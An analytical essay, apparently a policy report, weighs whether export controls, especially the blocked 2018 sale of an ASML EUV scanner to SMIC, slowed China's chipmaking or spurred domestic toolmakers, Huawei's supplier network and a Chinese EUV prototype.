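SMIC placed the order with ASML in April 2018. DutchNews' *Chip machinery maker ASML wins first order from China* (2018) gave the price as $120 million and reported that TSMC had ordered eight EUV machines, Samsung six and Intel three. Delivery was due by the end of 2019, according to eeNews Europe. ASML does not name its customers, but SMIC came close to confirming the order in November 2019, when it told a Shanghai newspaper that the delivery was still at the "paperwork" stage, according to South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports*.

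The Dutch government had at first granted ASML an export licence. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (January 2020) relies mostly on unnamed sources for its account of what happened next. US officials looked for a legal way to stop the sale. They could have required a US licence if American parts made up more than 25 per cent of the machine's value, but a Commerce Department audit found the share was too low.

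US officials then tried to persuade the Dutch government to block the sale. They held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop it. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired the technology. Shortly afterwards, the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence, which had expired on 30 June.

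A Dutch government database shows that the licence expired unused and that no new one followed in the eight weeks normally allowed for a renewal. The reason for the Dutch decision is less certain. ASML denied bowing to US pressure and said it was waiting for a licence, but Washington could still have pressed the government that issues the licences. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 paper by the former Pentagon official Gregory Allen, adds that the Dutch defence ministry strongly supported limiting EUV exports to China. The Dutch might therefore have refused later sales without American pressure, but they had approved this one before the American campaign began.

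### What SMIC had planned to do with the machine

One scanner is too few for a production line, so SMIC probably wanted it for development. Industry sources told Allen that ASML was ready to ship it and that SMIC planned to develop its EUV process with European laboratories such as IMEC, a Belgian research centre. According to the letter that Zafar published in translation, Liang Mong-song was still waiting for the machine in December 2020 so that full development of 5 nm and 3 nm could begin.

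If the letter is genuine, it is the best document supporting the claim that controls slowed China. It shows that the block changed SMIC's plans, though it cannot show that those plans would have succeeded.

Without EUV, SMIC has had to use immersion DUV for each later process. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. A modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the extra hours come from multi-patterning the dozen or so most critical layers. The report also cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent. The scanner-hour estimate follows fairly directly from the physics of multi-patterning, but the cost and yield figures are much less certain because SMIC publishes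 neither.

### An unrestricted SMIC

Christopher Miller's commentary *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the fullest account of what might have happened without the controls. In his scenario, SMIC receives its first EUV machine in 2019 and later buys many more. Beijing invests more because it sees a national champion within reach of the frontier. SMIC then outgrows Samsung and Intel to become the largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Western firms invest less because they expect SMIC to push down profits, as they have done in older kinds of chips, for which China could buy the tools freely. The memory maker CXMT also gets better tools and a shorter path to making HBM.

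Miller contrasts this with China's actual position in mid-2025, when it was a marginal producer of AI chips and Huawei's largest supplier was a shell company that had illegally obtained chips from TSMC.

Only the first EUV machine is documented, but there is fair evidence that SMIC could have afforded more. KrASIA's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC inks deal worth USD 1.2 billion with ASML* reports that SMIC spent $1.2 billion with ASML in the twelve months from March 2020, under an agreement that ASML said covered DUV. At $120 million to $150 million each, the same money would have bought eight to ten EUV machines, about as many as TSMC had on order in 2018.

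The remaining steps are judgements, which Miller marks with "likely" and "probably". If four independent steps each had an 80 per cent chance, all four would come true only 41 per cent of the time. Miller's steps are not independent, since a SMIC with many EUV machines would have found it easier to attract state money, so the scenario is more probable than that calculation suggests. A defender of the controls needs to show only that SMIC would have made more or better chips without them than it does now, not that it would have done as well as Miller describes.

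Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, more cautiously told a Senate subcommittee that without the block on EUV and other advanced tools, "it is possible" that Chinese chipmakers would be "at or near parity with the global leaders". Part of Allen's reasoning is that toolmakers also provide expertise. They train their customers, and before October 2022 their work in China could include repairs, troubleshooting and, according to industry sources, sometimes contract research on advanced processes. If SMIC had been able to buy EUV machines, it would also have had help from ASML's engineers.

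Allen thinks the controls changed what equipment China bought but did not greatly reduce its total spending on it. In this account, China bought fewer advanced tools and more older ones, and the advanced tools went to fabs in other countries. China was likely to expand its chip production on a huge scale whatever the United States did, but more of the new capacity is for older chips.

Chris McGuire told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that China's most advanced logic production was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by late 2025. The gap would be expected to widen if the controls worked, but it could also have widened because TSMC sped up. McGuire helped develop the policy and so has some stake in its success, although his testimony describes the controls as "working—but not well enough".

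### Later nodes, volume and memory

The claim that the controls slowed China combines separate claims about later nodes, volume and memory chips, and the evidence for each is different.

The claim about later nodes applies only beyond 7 nm. According to DigiTimes, Liang had said that N+1 and N+2 needed no EUV, and Allen accepts in his 2023 paper that SMIC could still buy everything it needed for 7 nm despite the block. Allen thinks that in 2021 SMIC mainly lacked experience with the equipment it already had.

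Some observers expected the controls to hold China back more than they did. In 2019 eeNews Europe wrote that SMIC needed EUV to make 7 nm chips. In August 2022 Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Export Controls Are Quietly Frustrating China's Ambitions* said that SMIC was unlikely to mass-produce advanced chips in the foreseeable future without EUV. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro went on sale a year later with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC. Both forecasts ignored TSMC's 7 nm process, which used only DUV. The case for delay is much stronger at 5 nm, because no major international chipmaker had gone into mass production at that node without EUV, as Allen noted in 2023.

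The controls may have held down volume by limiting the supply of tools and by making each wafer take longer to produce. Some of the evidence comes from SMIC's own plans. In 2017 it announced two advanced fabs in Shanghai, SN1 and SN2, each with an eventual target of 35,000 wafers a month. It expected SN1 to reach that target by the end of 2022 but gave no date for SN2. In 2023 an industry source told Allen that the two fabs together had reached 35,000, half the combined target. That figure depends on a single unnamed source, and weak demand for 14 nm chips may explain part of the shortfall. SMIC's management also said in early 2021, soon after the US listed the company, that it would concentrate on capacity for older, non-FinFET processes, according to DigiTimes.

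However, the controls were loose for a long time. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the US approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers, although not all of those sales necessarily went ahead. Fuller (2023) argues in *Tech War or Phony War* that loose licensing after October 2022 also made the setbacks smaller than observers had first expected. McGuire reports that China bought about 90 immersion DUV machines from ASML in 2024, about 70 per cent of the company's worldwide total, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Many will have gone to fabs making older chips, but at that rate of buying China would not be short of scanners for long. The American Enterprise Institute expects China's existing machines to be enough to meet Huawei's 2026 target, and therefore believes that the controls have held down production volume but that the effect is wearing off.

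The effect on memory is easiest to see at YMTC, the flash maker. The US put the company under a near-total export ban in December 2022, and YMTC had to abandon plans for a 232-layer product. Because the product was already planned, the loss is clear without estimating what would have happened without controls. The setback seems to have been temporary. With subsidies, Dutch and Japanese machines, earlier purchases from the US and better Chinese tools, YMTC was confident enough by 2023 to restart advanced production. Fujian Jinhua, a DRAM maker that the US listed in 2018, fared worse and nearly went out of business, according to McGuire.

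The argument about CXMT and HBM is weaker. CXMT cannot buy EUV machines, but TechInsights' *SK Hynix's $8 Billion Bet* (2026) reports that CXMT's South Korean rival SK hynix has ordered about $8 billion worth for delivery by the end of 2027. The order shows that a leading HBM maker values EUV highly, but not that HBM requires it. The American company Micron has sold competitive HBM made from DRAM that it printed without EUV. If the controls held CXMT back in HBM, restrictions on other tools probably slowed it more than the lack of EUV did.

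### How fast SMIC could have learned EUV

Having an EUV machine does not guarantee that a company can make chips with it. Intel had three on order by May 2018 but did not sell a processor made with the technology until December 2023, more than five years later. Samsung had six on order in May 2018 and was much quicker. By January 2020, both it and TSMC were using EUV for 7 nm chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Government Pressured Dutch Officials Against Giving Chinese Access*. All three companies had worked on EUV for years before placing those orders, so neither interval measures how long a beginner would need.

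SMIC would have begun with less experience than any of them, but by late 2019 other customers had already dealt with many of the machine's early faults, and SMIC could have drawn on ASML and IMEC for help. It also had good engineers. In 2023 Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis suggested that SMIC was arguably at most a few years behind Intel and Samsung despite the restrictions, and credited its staff, including many who had worked at TSMC.

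If SMIC had received its EUV machine at the end of 2019 and then taken as long as Intel, it would have been selling EUV-made chips by about the middle of 2025. This is a rough calculation, and SMIC might have been slower than Intel. It suggests that the block held SMIC back little in the first two or three years, when an EUV process would probably not have been ready, and has held it back more since. People who called the block a failure when the Mate 60 Pro appeared in 2023 may have judged it too early.

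### Whether Huawei would have come to SMIC

A weakness of Miller's scenario is that it removes all the controls at once, including the foreign direct product rule, which ended Huawei's very successful partnership with TSMC. Allen recalls that Huawei launched a 7 nm phone processor within weeks of Apple in 2018 and a 7 nm AI chip in 2019, ahead of Nvidia's first in 2020. Without the rule, Huawei would have had little reason to move its most valuable designs to SMIC, which was years behind TSMC. SMIC might then have had EUV machines but no large customer willing to pay for the poor yields of a new process.

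One reply is that Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, was already among SMIC's customers. Another is that Beijing had ordered government agencies to replace foreign technology within three years, but Huawei was preparing to meet that demand with chips made by TSMC, so the order might not have helped SMIC. Miller answers that Chinese technology firms wanted AI chips in large numbers, and that SMIC, with advanced tools, might have met their demand by making Huawei's designs. That is plausible for later years, but it does not explain who would have bought SMIC's first and worst EUV chips. No document shows what Huawei would have done.

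The argument that controls slowed Chinese production is strongest for controls on machines, as considering the EUV block alone shows. If the Dutch had allowed the EUV machine to be exported and the US had still cut Huawei off from TSMC, SMIC would have had both EUV and a captive customer, and China would very probably be making more advanced chips than it is today. If the US had instead blocked EUV but left Huawei with TSMC, China would have had access to better chips but made fewer of its own.

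### Whether Beijing would have spent as much

Allen uses Chinese policy documents from before 2018 to answer critics who say American pressure made Beijing spend so heavily. If the critics are right, an unrestricted SMIC would have had better machines but less money. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also by Allen, traces the goal of self-sufficiency in chips to a 2006 national science plan. China's main state chip fund dates from 2014, and a September 2015 roadmap called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030. Research spending by eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls began, with no obvious jump when they did.

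These documents show that Beijing would have spent a great deal without the controls, but not that it would have spent as much as it did. Allen's own account suggests that controls had some effect, since self-sufficiency in chips rose from an industrial priority to a national security priority after the US cut off the telecoms firm ZTE in April 2018. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* reports that a senior US official said China's drive to remove foreign technology was "already an eleven" on a scale of one to ten before October 2022. But Huawei and SMIC were both on the Entity List by then, so the remark doesn't show how hard China would have pushed without any controls.

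Those who think the controls slowed China have a better reply, which is that more money and determination need not produce faster progress. China came to dominate solar panels and became a leader in electric cars without export controls to spur it, and foreign firms helped. Tesla's Shanghai factory, which now buys over 95 per cent of its parts locally, trained many suppliers that later served its rivals. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) accepts that the controls intensified Beijing's efforts, but argues that unrestricted sales of chip tools also help China replace foreign tools, because its engineers learn from the machines and from the people who service them. Allen cautions that the comparison has limits, since chipmaking tools are far more complex than solar equipment. Even so, extra subsidies would have to be very productive to make up for a machine that SMIC could not buy.

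China has also been trying to build its own EUV machine. All About Industries, citing Reuters, reported that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen by December 2025. Huawei was reportedly aiming for volume production with EUV by 2027, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. ASML's history suggests a longer wait, since it delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006 and chipmakers did not use the technology in volume until about 2019. If the Chinese machine works, the block will have delayed China by some years rather than stopped it permanently. Meanwhile, the leading chipmakers are adopting newer machines. In September 2026 Samsung and TSMC announced plans to use ASML's next generation of EUV machines, which print finer features and cost up to $400 million each, as Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines,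 agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports.

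## The case that controls pushed China forward

Before the controls, Huawei sent its best designs to TSMC, and Chinese fabs bought most of their machines from American, Dutch and Japanese companies, because the foreign suppliers were better. This left SMIC and China's toolmakers with too few of the demanding customers they needed to improve. Some analysts argue that the United States solved this problem when it cut off the foreign suppliers, because Chinese companies then had to buy from one another. Beijing had spent years trying to bring this about with subsidies.

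Some people who say the controls pushed China forward mean only that China now depends less on foreign suppliers than it would have without them. Others make the much stronger claim that China's technology is more advanced than it would have been. For example, a fab that replaces an American etching machine with an equally good Chinese one becomes less dependent on foreign suppliers without making better chips.

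In *Innovation under Pressure*, an essay for the journal American Affairs, Triolo (2026) writes that the controls, especially those of October 2022, added "rocket fuel" to Chinese toolmakers' attempts to get into the country's leading fabs, and that these toolmakers are reaching the frontier faster as a result. Triolo is more cautious about the chips themselves, and describes SMIC's yields on Huawei's designs as low.

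CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, mainly makes the weaker claim. They accept that the controls have limited China's ability to go beyond 7 nm in the near term, but think the controls' main effect has been to speed up the use of Chinese equipment and chips. They also make a version of the stronger claim, that the controls are stimulating original Chinese innovation and not just copying, and cite recent advances in packaging, lithography and system design. They go further in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, writing that China's response could produce breakthroughs that surpass the current state of the art.

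### Huawei's move from TSMC to SMIC

Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until the foreign direct product rule cut it off in September 2020. It was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, among the first to use its 5 nm process, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), the first public report from SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory. After the cut-off, Huawei used Qualcomm processors in its best phones, but US controls limited it to 4G versions. It returned to its own designs in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S. SMIC made that chip and its successors, the Kirin 9010, 9020 and 9030.

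Huawei brought SMIC production volume and design experience as well as money. A foundry raises its yield by running many wafers, tracing the faults and adjusting the process, and a customer with large, steady orders pays for that learning. An experienced designer can also adapt its circuits to what the fab does well, which engineers call design-technology co-optimisation. STEEL Team and colleagues found that SMIC's N+3 process relies heavily on it. For example, each transistor has only two fins, and the gate contact sits directly above the transistor instead of beside it, which makes the circuit cells shorter. Such choices require the designer and foundry to work closely together, as Huawei had done with TSMC for years.

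The best evidence that the controls pushed Chinese companies to SMIC comes from comparing those that lost access to foreign suppliers with those that did not. In early 2026 the phone maker Xiaomi, which was not on the Entity List, still used TSMC's 3 nm process for its phone processors, according to Triolo. The telecoms firm ZTE, also unlisted, could still buy advanced processors from Qualcomm. But the AI-chip designers Biren, Moore Threads and several others had lost access to TSMC when the United States listed them, and SMIC had agreed to give them limited capacity. All these companies face the same government policy of self-reliance, so that policy alone does not explain why only some of them moved. The comparison is imperfect, since Beijing probably puts more pressure on AI-chip designers than on phone makers.

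Huawei's orders cannot explain how SMIC developed its 7 nm process. A new process takes years to develop, and if Liang Mong-song's letter is accurate, SMIC had finished this one by December 2020, only three months after Huawei lost access to TSMC. The orders mattered more between then and August 2023, as SMIC went from making small mining chips to producing a full phone processor in volume. They probably mattered for N+3 too.

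Some of this demand was political. Triolo reports that Beijing pressed SMIC to give Huawei most of its advanced capacity, and that SMIC had to push its ASML machines beyond their intended capabilities. But Beijing would have had much less reason to intervene if Huawei could still have ordered from TSMC, so the US rule is also part of the explanation.

SMIC's sales figures are limited evidence that controls pushed China forward in advanced chips, because most of what the company sells is not advanced. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that customers in China provided 90.8 per cent of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and American customers 7.8 per cent. SMIC clearly depends on domestic demand, but its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the quarter's better-than-expected sales to AI-related products such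 as power, specialty memory and controller chips, few of which need an advanced node.

In Huawei's case, the stronger claim probably holds for the number of advanced chips China makes but not for the quality of Huawei's own chips, because Huawei lost access to a better manufacturer.

### How Chinese tools got into Chinese fabs

Chinese fabs had a practical reason to avoid Chinese tools. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and one unreliable tool can ruin wafers after weeks of work. A fab therefore has to qualify a new tool before using it, by running test wafers for months and comparing the results with those from a proven tool. This is expensive, and the fab gains little if it can buy the proven tool instead. The toolmaker, meanwhile, cannot find the faults that appear only in production until a fab uses its tool there. Beijing had supported its toolmakers since 2014, but CSIS reports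 that they still had only a small part of their home market in 2021, because few customers wanted their products.

The controls gave Chinese fabs that had lost their American suppliers, or feared they might, a strong reason to qualify Chinese tools, even if those tools were worse. Once a fab uses a tool in production, the toolmaker can improve it from experience. Triolo says this has taken AMEC and Naura, China's leading makers of etching and deposition tools, from copying foreign machines to improving their own designs.

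Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen a good deal, though very unevenly:

| Equipment or material | Chinese suppliers' position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All chipmaking equipment, before the controls tightened | 10–15 per cent of the Chinese market | CSIS |
| All chipmaking equipment, 2024 | 25 per cent | CSIS |
| All chipmaking equipment, 2025 | 35 per cent | CSIS |
| Etching and thin-film deposition | 40 per cent | CSIS |
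| Oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28 nm production | 60 per cent, from Naura alone | CSIS |

Chinese companies have barely started making lithography machines. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts their output at five a year, compared with ASML's 130. Chinese suppliers are also weak in materials, with less than 1 per cent of the market for the resist that immersion scanners need, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

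The rise from 10–15 per cent to 35 per cent came after the controls, but they may not have caused it. China was also building many new fabs for older chips, where its toolmakers might have gained sales anyway. The memory makers provide better evidence because they lost their American suppliers at different times. YMTC lost American tools and servicing in 2022, and CXMT lost them in January 2025. Triolo reports that AMEC and Naura replaced American suppliers at both companies, and that YMTC used to make American and Japanese toolmakers compete for its business but now manages with the two Chinese firms. A general trend towards Chinese tools would not explain why a company suddenly stopped buying from its main suppliers.

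Triolo also writes that YMTC has a fully domestic production line for advanced flash memory. That is hard to accept without more detail, since YMTC was relying partly on Dutch and Japanese machines in 2023. Flash also suits Chinese toolmakers, because chipmakers increase its storage capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which takes a lot of etching and deposition but doesn't need lithography as fine as a processor does.

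American toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that Chinese fabs were replacing American tools. They said many of them were still selling more to China each year, but much less than they would have otherwise. They want looser controls, so they have a reason to stress their losses.

A more serious objection is that Chinese tools have gained most where the work is easiest, and CSIS itself thinks the gains probably come from equipment for older nodes. According to Triolo, Chinese officials began informally telling companies in late 2025 that at least half the tools in new capacity should be Chinese, and they typically reject proposals that fall short. But this guidance seems to apply mainly to older chips, and officials allow much more leeway for advanced production. Chinese tools have still played some part at China's advanced fabs, where Triolo describes Naura's machines as a cornerstone of multi-patterning.

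A high average share can also hide a continuing dependence. A fab needs every type of tool on its line, so one that buys all its etching machines in China still stops if it cannot get scanners or keep them running. After the Mate 60 Pro appeared, Harjani argued in a piece for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that China depended entirely on foreign technology to design and manufacture chips below 10 nm. That is now an overstatement, but it is still close to true for lithography.

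### China's immersion scanners

For that reason, the most important Chinese tool of 2026 is an immersion scanner. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, is leading production, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company has absorbed teams from SMEE, the country's older lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. The plan is to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong (another foundry) and CXMT. Reuters' source said the machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's.

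Huawei has been organising much of this work. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei invests in lithography suppliers and helps get their machines into fabs, including SMIC's. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein compared its role to project management. A chip designer with secure access to TSMC would have had little reason to take on that job. The Financial Times also reported that the main machine uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the machine does use Zeiss lenses, it is less domestic than its makers suggest, and tighter controls on lenses could delay it.

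It is unclear whether the controls made the scanner arrive any earlier. In February 2026 even Triolo, a strong believer in Chinese toolmakers, expected mass production only in the second half of 2027, and it began sooner. But the state's 2015 roadmap had called for such a scanner before 2025, and SMEE missed its own late 2022 deadline for finishing one by about three years. Governments often miss such targets, so the scanner might have come even later without the controls.

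The new scanners also will not soon affect how many advanced chips China can make. Triolo writes that SMIC already has enough ASML machines for the critical layers of its 7 nm chips, and that the Chinese scanner is probably aimed at 28 nm for now. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasts the first deliveries with a forecast from a month earlier, in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would reach commercial-scale immersion lithography in the mid-2030s. The deliveries do not refute that forecast, since five machines that still need testing are not commercial scale. For now, they are more useful as a backup in case Western governments stop ASML from selling or servicing its machines.

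### State money and coordination after 2022

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually known as the Big Fund, is Beijing's main investment vehicle for the chip industry. Harjani gives 138.7 billion yuan for its first round in 2014 and 200 billion for its second in 2019. The third round, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The fund had been raising money every five years, so another round was due in about 2024 even without the controls of October 2022, though people often cite the third round as a response to them.

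At most, the controls explain why the third round was so large. The second round was 44 per cent bigger than the first, and the third was 72 per cent bigger than the second. If the third had grown only as fast as the second, it would have been about 288 billion yuan, which is about 56 billion yuan (nearly $8 billion) less than it was. This estimate is very rough, because two earlier rounds are too few to establish a trend and the first controls may already have enlarged the 2019 round. But it is a better estimate of what the controls might have added than the full $47 billion.

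Officials have also been slow to spend the money. According to Triolo, corruption scandals in the earlier rounds made them cautious, and as of early 2026 few details of the fund's investments were available. The third round therefore cannot have contributed much to the Kirin 9000S, which went on sale nine months before the fund existed, and it probably contributed little to N+3.

The change in how Beijing spends may matter more than the amount. According to CSIS, the government used to put most of its support into manufacturing because it assumed China could keep buying Western technology, but it now spends heavily on research. Coordination has changed too. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang now oversees chip policy, and according to Triolo, he and the state planning agency have backed Huawei as the leader of a network of roughly two thousand companies. Before the controls, Huawei had neither the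 need nor the authority to direct such a network.

It is less clear that this makes the industry more efficient. The industry ministry, which oversees the Big Fund, thinks Huawei has too much influence, and other firms complain that it poaches their engineers. The new network is building its own fabs in Shenzhen and Dongguan while SMIC struggles to meet demand, so China may be funding some of the same learning twice. Triolo reports that Huawei aims for about 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2028, but traces the figure to an unofficial meeting summary that circulated online and that state media never confirmed.

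Chinese commentators tend to give the controls less credit than American critics do. In *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the economist Liu Gang attributes the progress to accumulated technology, sustained research spending and policy support. The article itself says only that US restrictions added urgency. A state newspaper would rather credit Beijing than Washington, but Liu has a point, because state programmes for chips are much older than the controls.

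### Design software and stacked chips

A fab that cannot get better machines may still make better chips if designers find other ways to improve them. Huawei's main attempt is LogicFolding, which splits a chip's circuitry between stacked layers so that signals travel shorter distances. In September 2026, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, called the technique a way to raise capability when access to some technologies is restricted, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). He also said that EUV was key to making advanced chips and that China still relied on DUV.

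Yu's statement is good evidence of Huawei's motive, but it does not show that China would have lacked chip stacking without the controls. Chipmakers elsewhere stack chips even with full access to EUV, because shrinking transistors has become so expensive. The controls probably made Huawei adopt stacking sooner and rely on it more. If Huawei had also had access to a TSMC process, it would presumably have used both.

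Chinese companies have made only small inroads in chip design software, where the controls have done little to cut off foreign supply. Those inroads are mostly in software for older chips. Engineers lay out and check chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, most of it from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. The US government briefly stopped new sales and support to China in 2025, but Triolo thinks it has largely given up trying to control these tools. Most Chinese designers can still buy them, and HiSilicon, which cannot, appears to get them through a secondary market.

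AMEC and Naura grew quickly in memory fabs that had lost American tools, while Chinese EDA companies, whose customers had lost much less, did not. This suggests that Chinese suppliers grow mainly when their customers lose the foreign alternative, but it does not prove it, because advanced EDA software may also be harder to develop than an etching machine.

Announcements about Chinese chip-design software need careful reading. In October 2025, news reports said that a company linked to the toolmaker SiCarrier, part of Huawei's network, had presented new chip-design software, but Triolo says it was a tool for designing circuit boards and filled no existing gap. In November 2026, Huawei presented work with the Chinese firm Phlexing to integrate EDA tools, according to TransMedia's *Huawei supera una nueva barrera para fabricar chips avanzados* (2026), a short report from a Chilean website. That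 would be real progress if the tools can handle a whole advanced design. But STEEL Team and colleagues found only one set of standard circuit cells in the Kirin 9030, whereas designers using TSMC's comparable process can mix two. They think this is probably because of SMIC's smaller customer base and the limits of Chinese design software.

### The Chinese EUV machine

The most ambitious Chinese project is to replace the EUV machine that SMIC ordered and never received. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. By December 2025 the prototype was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. EUV light has to be directed by extremely precise mirrors, and the team's main problem was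 that it could not get any as good as those Zeiss makes for ASML.

There is fairly good evidence that the controls shaped this project. Reuters describes the prototype as the result of a six-year government effort, which would put its start in 2019, when the Dutch licence lapsed and the United States listed Huawei. That same year, China began recruiting chip experts from abroad, with signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Retired ASML engineers worked in Shenzhen under false names, and the team salvaged parts from older ASML machines. China probably wouldn't have done all this if it could have bought the machine from ASML.

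Yet the project is not clearly ahead of earlier plans. The 2015 roadmap called for a domestic EUV machine before 2030. The government wants the project to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the work told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Reuters' sources also said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips.

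No news report since then has shown a working production machine. In August 2026 James reported that the prototype had still made no chips. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a separate EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of its parts were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, says that its power is 15 watts and that mass production is three to five years away. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more. A scanner's speed depends heavily on the power of its light, so a machine with the Chinese source would print wafers far too slowly for a commercial fab.

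Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless. Another, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, points out that state-backed projects need results to show their funders.

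Triolo is more hopeful, describing a best case in which Huawei's network makes small numbers of chips with EUV by 2027. That scenario depends on unverified reports that SiCarrier has had a prototype since early 2025 and is fitting other tools around it. Triolo also lists what China would need besides the scanner, including suitable resists, nearly flawless mask blanks and machines to write patterns on them. No Chinese company is known to make a mask writer comparable to the leading Austrian and Japanese ones. Of Triolo's three scenarios for 2029 and 2030, the one in which EUV is not ready for production by 2030 best fits Huawei's current plans.

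ASML was due to deliver SMIC's EUV machine by the end of 2019. If the Shenzhen project makes its first chips in 2030, China will have waited about ten years longer to use EUV, but it will have a machine whose sale and servicing no foreign government can block.

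## The case that progress came from earlier investment, hired engineers and foreign tools

Some analysts think the controls mattered less than either their supporters or their critics suppose. They argue that SMIC reached 7 nm because Beijing was already funding a chip industry, the company had hired people who had built such processes elsewhere, and it could still buy nearly every machine it needed. When SemiAnalysis reported on the MinerVa chip in 2022, it attributed SMIC's rise to state subsidies, engineers poached from TSMC and SMIC's own expertise.

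The dates fit this view fairly well. Liang Mong-song wrote in his letter that SMIC had finished developing 7 nm by December 2020, and CSIS reports that work on N+2, the process behind Huawei's Kirin 9000S, had begun by early 2020. Most of the development therefore came before the country-wide rules of October 2022. Some earlier controls already applied, and SMIC had lost its EUV machine in 2019. But SMIC did not need EUV for 7 nm, and under the early controls it could still buy most of what it did need.

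### State programmes before 2019

China's 2006 science plan set up state "mega projects" to pursue self-sufficiency in chips. The Big Fund followed in 2014, and Made in China 2025, a plan to replace imports in advanced industries, followed a year later. According to CSIS, the plan's technical roadmap called for Chinese suppliers to provide half of the equipment for 90–32 nm processes before 2020 and 30 per cent of the equipment for 20–14 nm processes before 2025. The toolmaker AMEC received money from the Big Fund in 2015, three years before the United States cut off ZTE.

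*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that China's direct state funding for the chip industry was about $73 billion between 2014 and 2021, excluding the Big Fund. Some of that money came after the first controls and may have been a response to them, so the total may overstate what Beijing would have spent anyway. SMIC's two advanced fabs in Shanghai are clearer evidence of earlier investment, since SMIC announced them in 2017 and one was producing 3,000 wafers a month by late 2019.

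The pattern of China's progress also gives some support to the view that it came from the earlier programmes. A 2024 Bernstein analysis cited by CSIS found that China would probably beat the targets it set in 2015 for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. CSIS concludes that the difficulty of each technology and the state of its market predict China's progress better than the controls do. But the targets were not equally ambitious, so beating one and missing another is only a rough measure of progress.

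### Liang's team

SMIC's major stakeholders invited Liang to join in 2017 to strengthen its research, according to Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020). SMIC credited him with more than 450 patents when it made him co-chief executive. A person close to the board told Caixin that some stakeholders had suggested working on chiplets, small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package. Liang had little interest in the idea and concentrated on 7 nm, although most of the equipment and materials for it had to come from abroad.

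Experienced engineers can save a foundry years because process development is largely trial and error. A 7 nm process has hundreds of steps, each with many possible settings, and a fault in one step may not show up until much later. Someone who has already made a similar process work knows which approaches fail and can use that knowledge without taking any documents from a former employer.

It is unclear how many such people came with Liang. Zafar writes that Liang brought 200 engineers from Samsung but gives no source. If the figure is right, they were at most a tenth of the 2,000 or more whom Liang says he led at SMIC. Even a small group could have had a large effect if its members ran the most difficult parts of the work.

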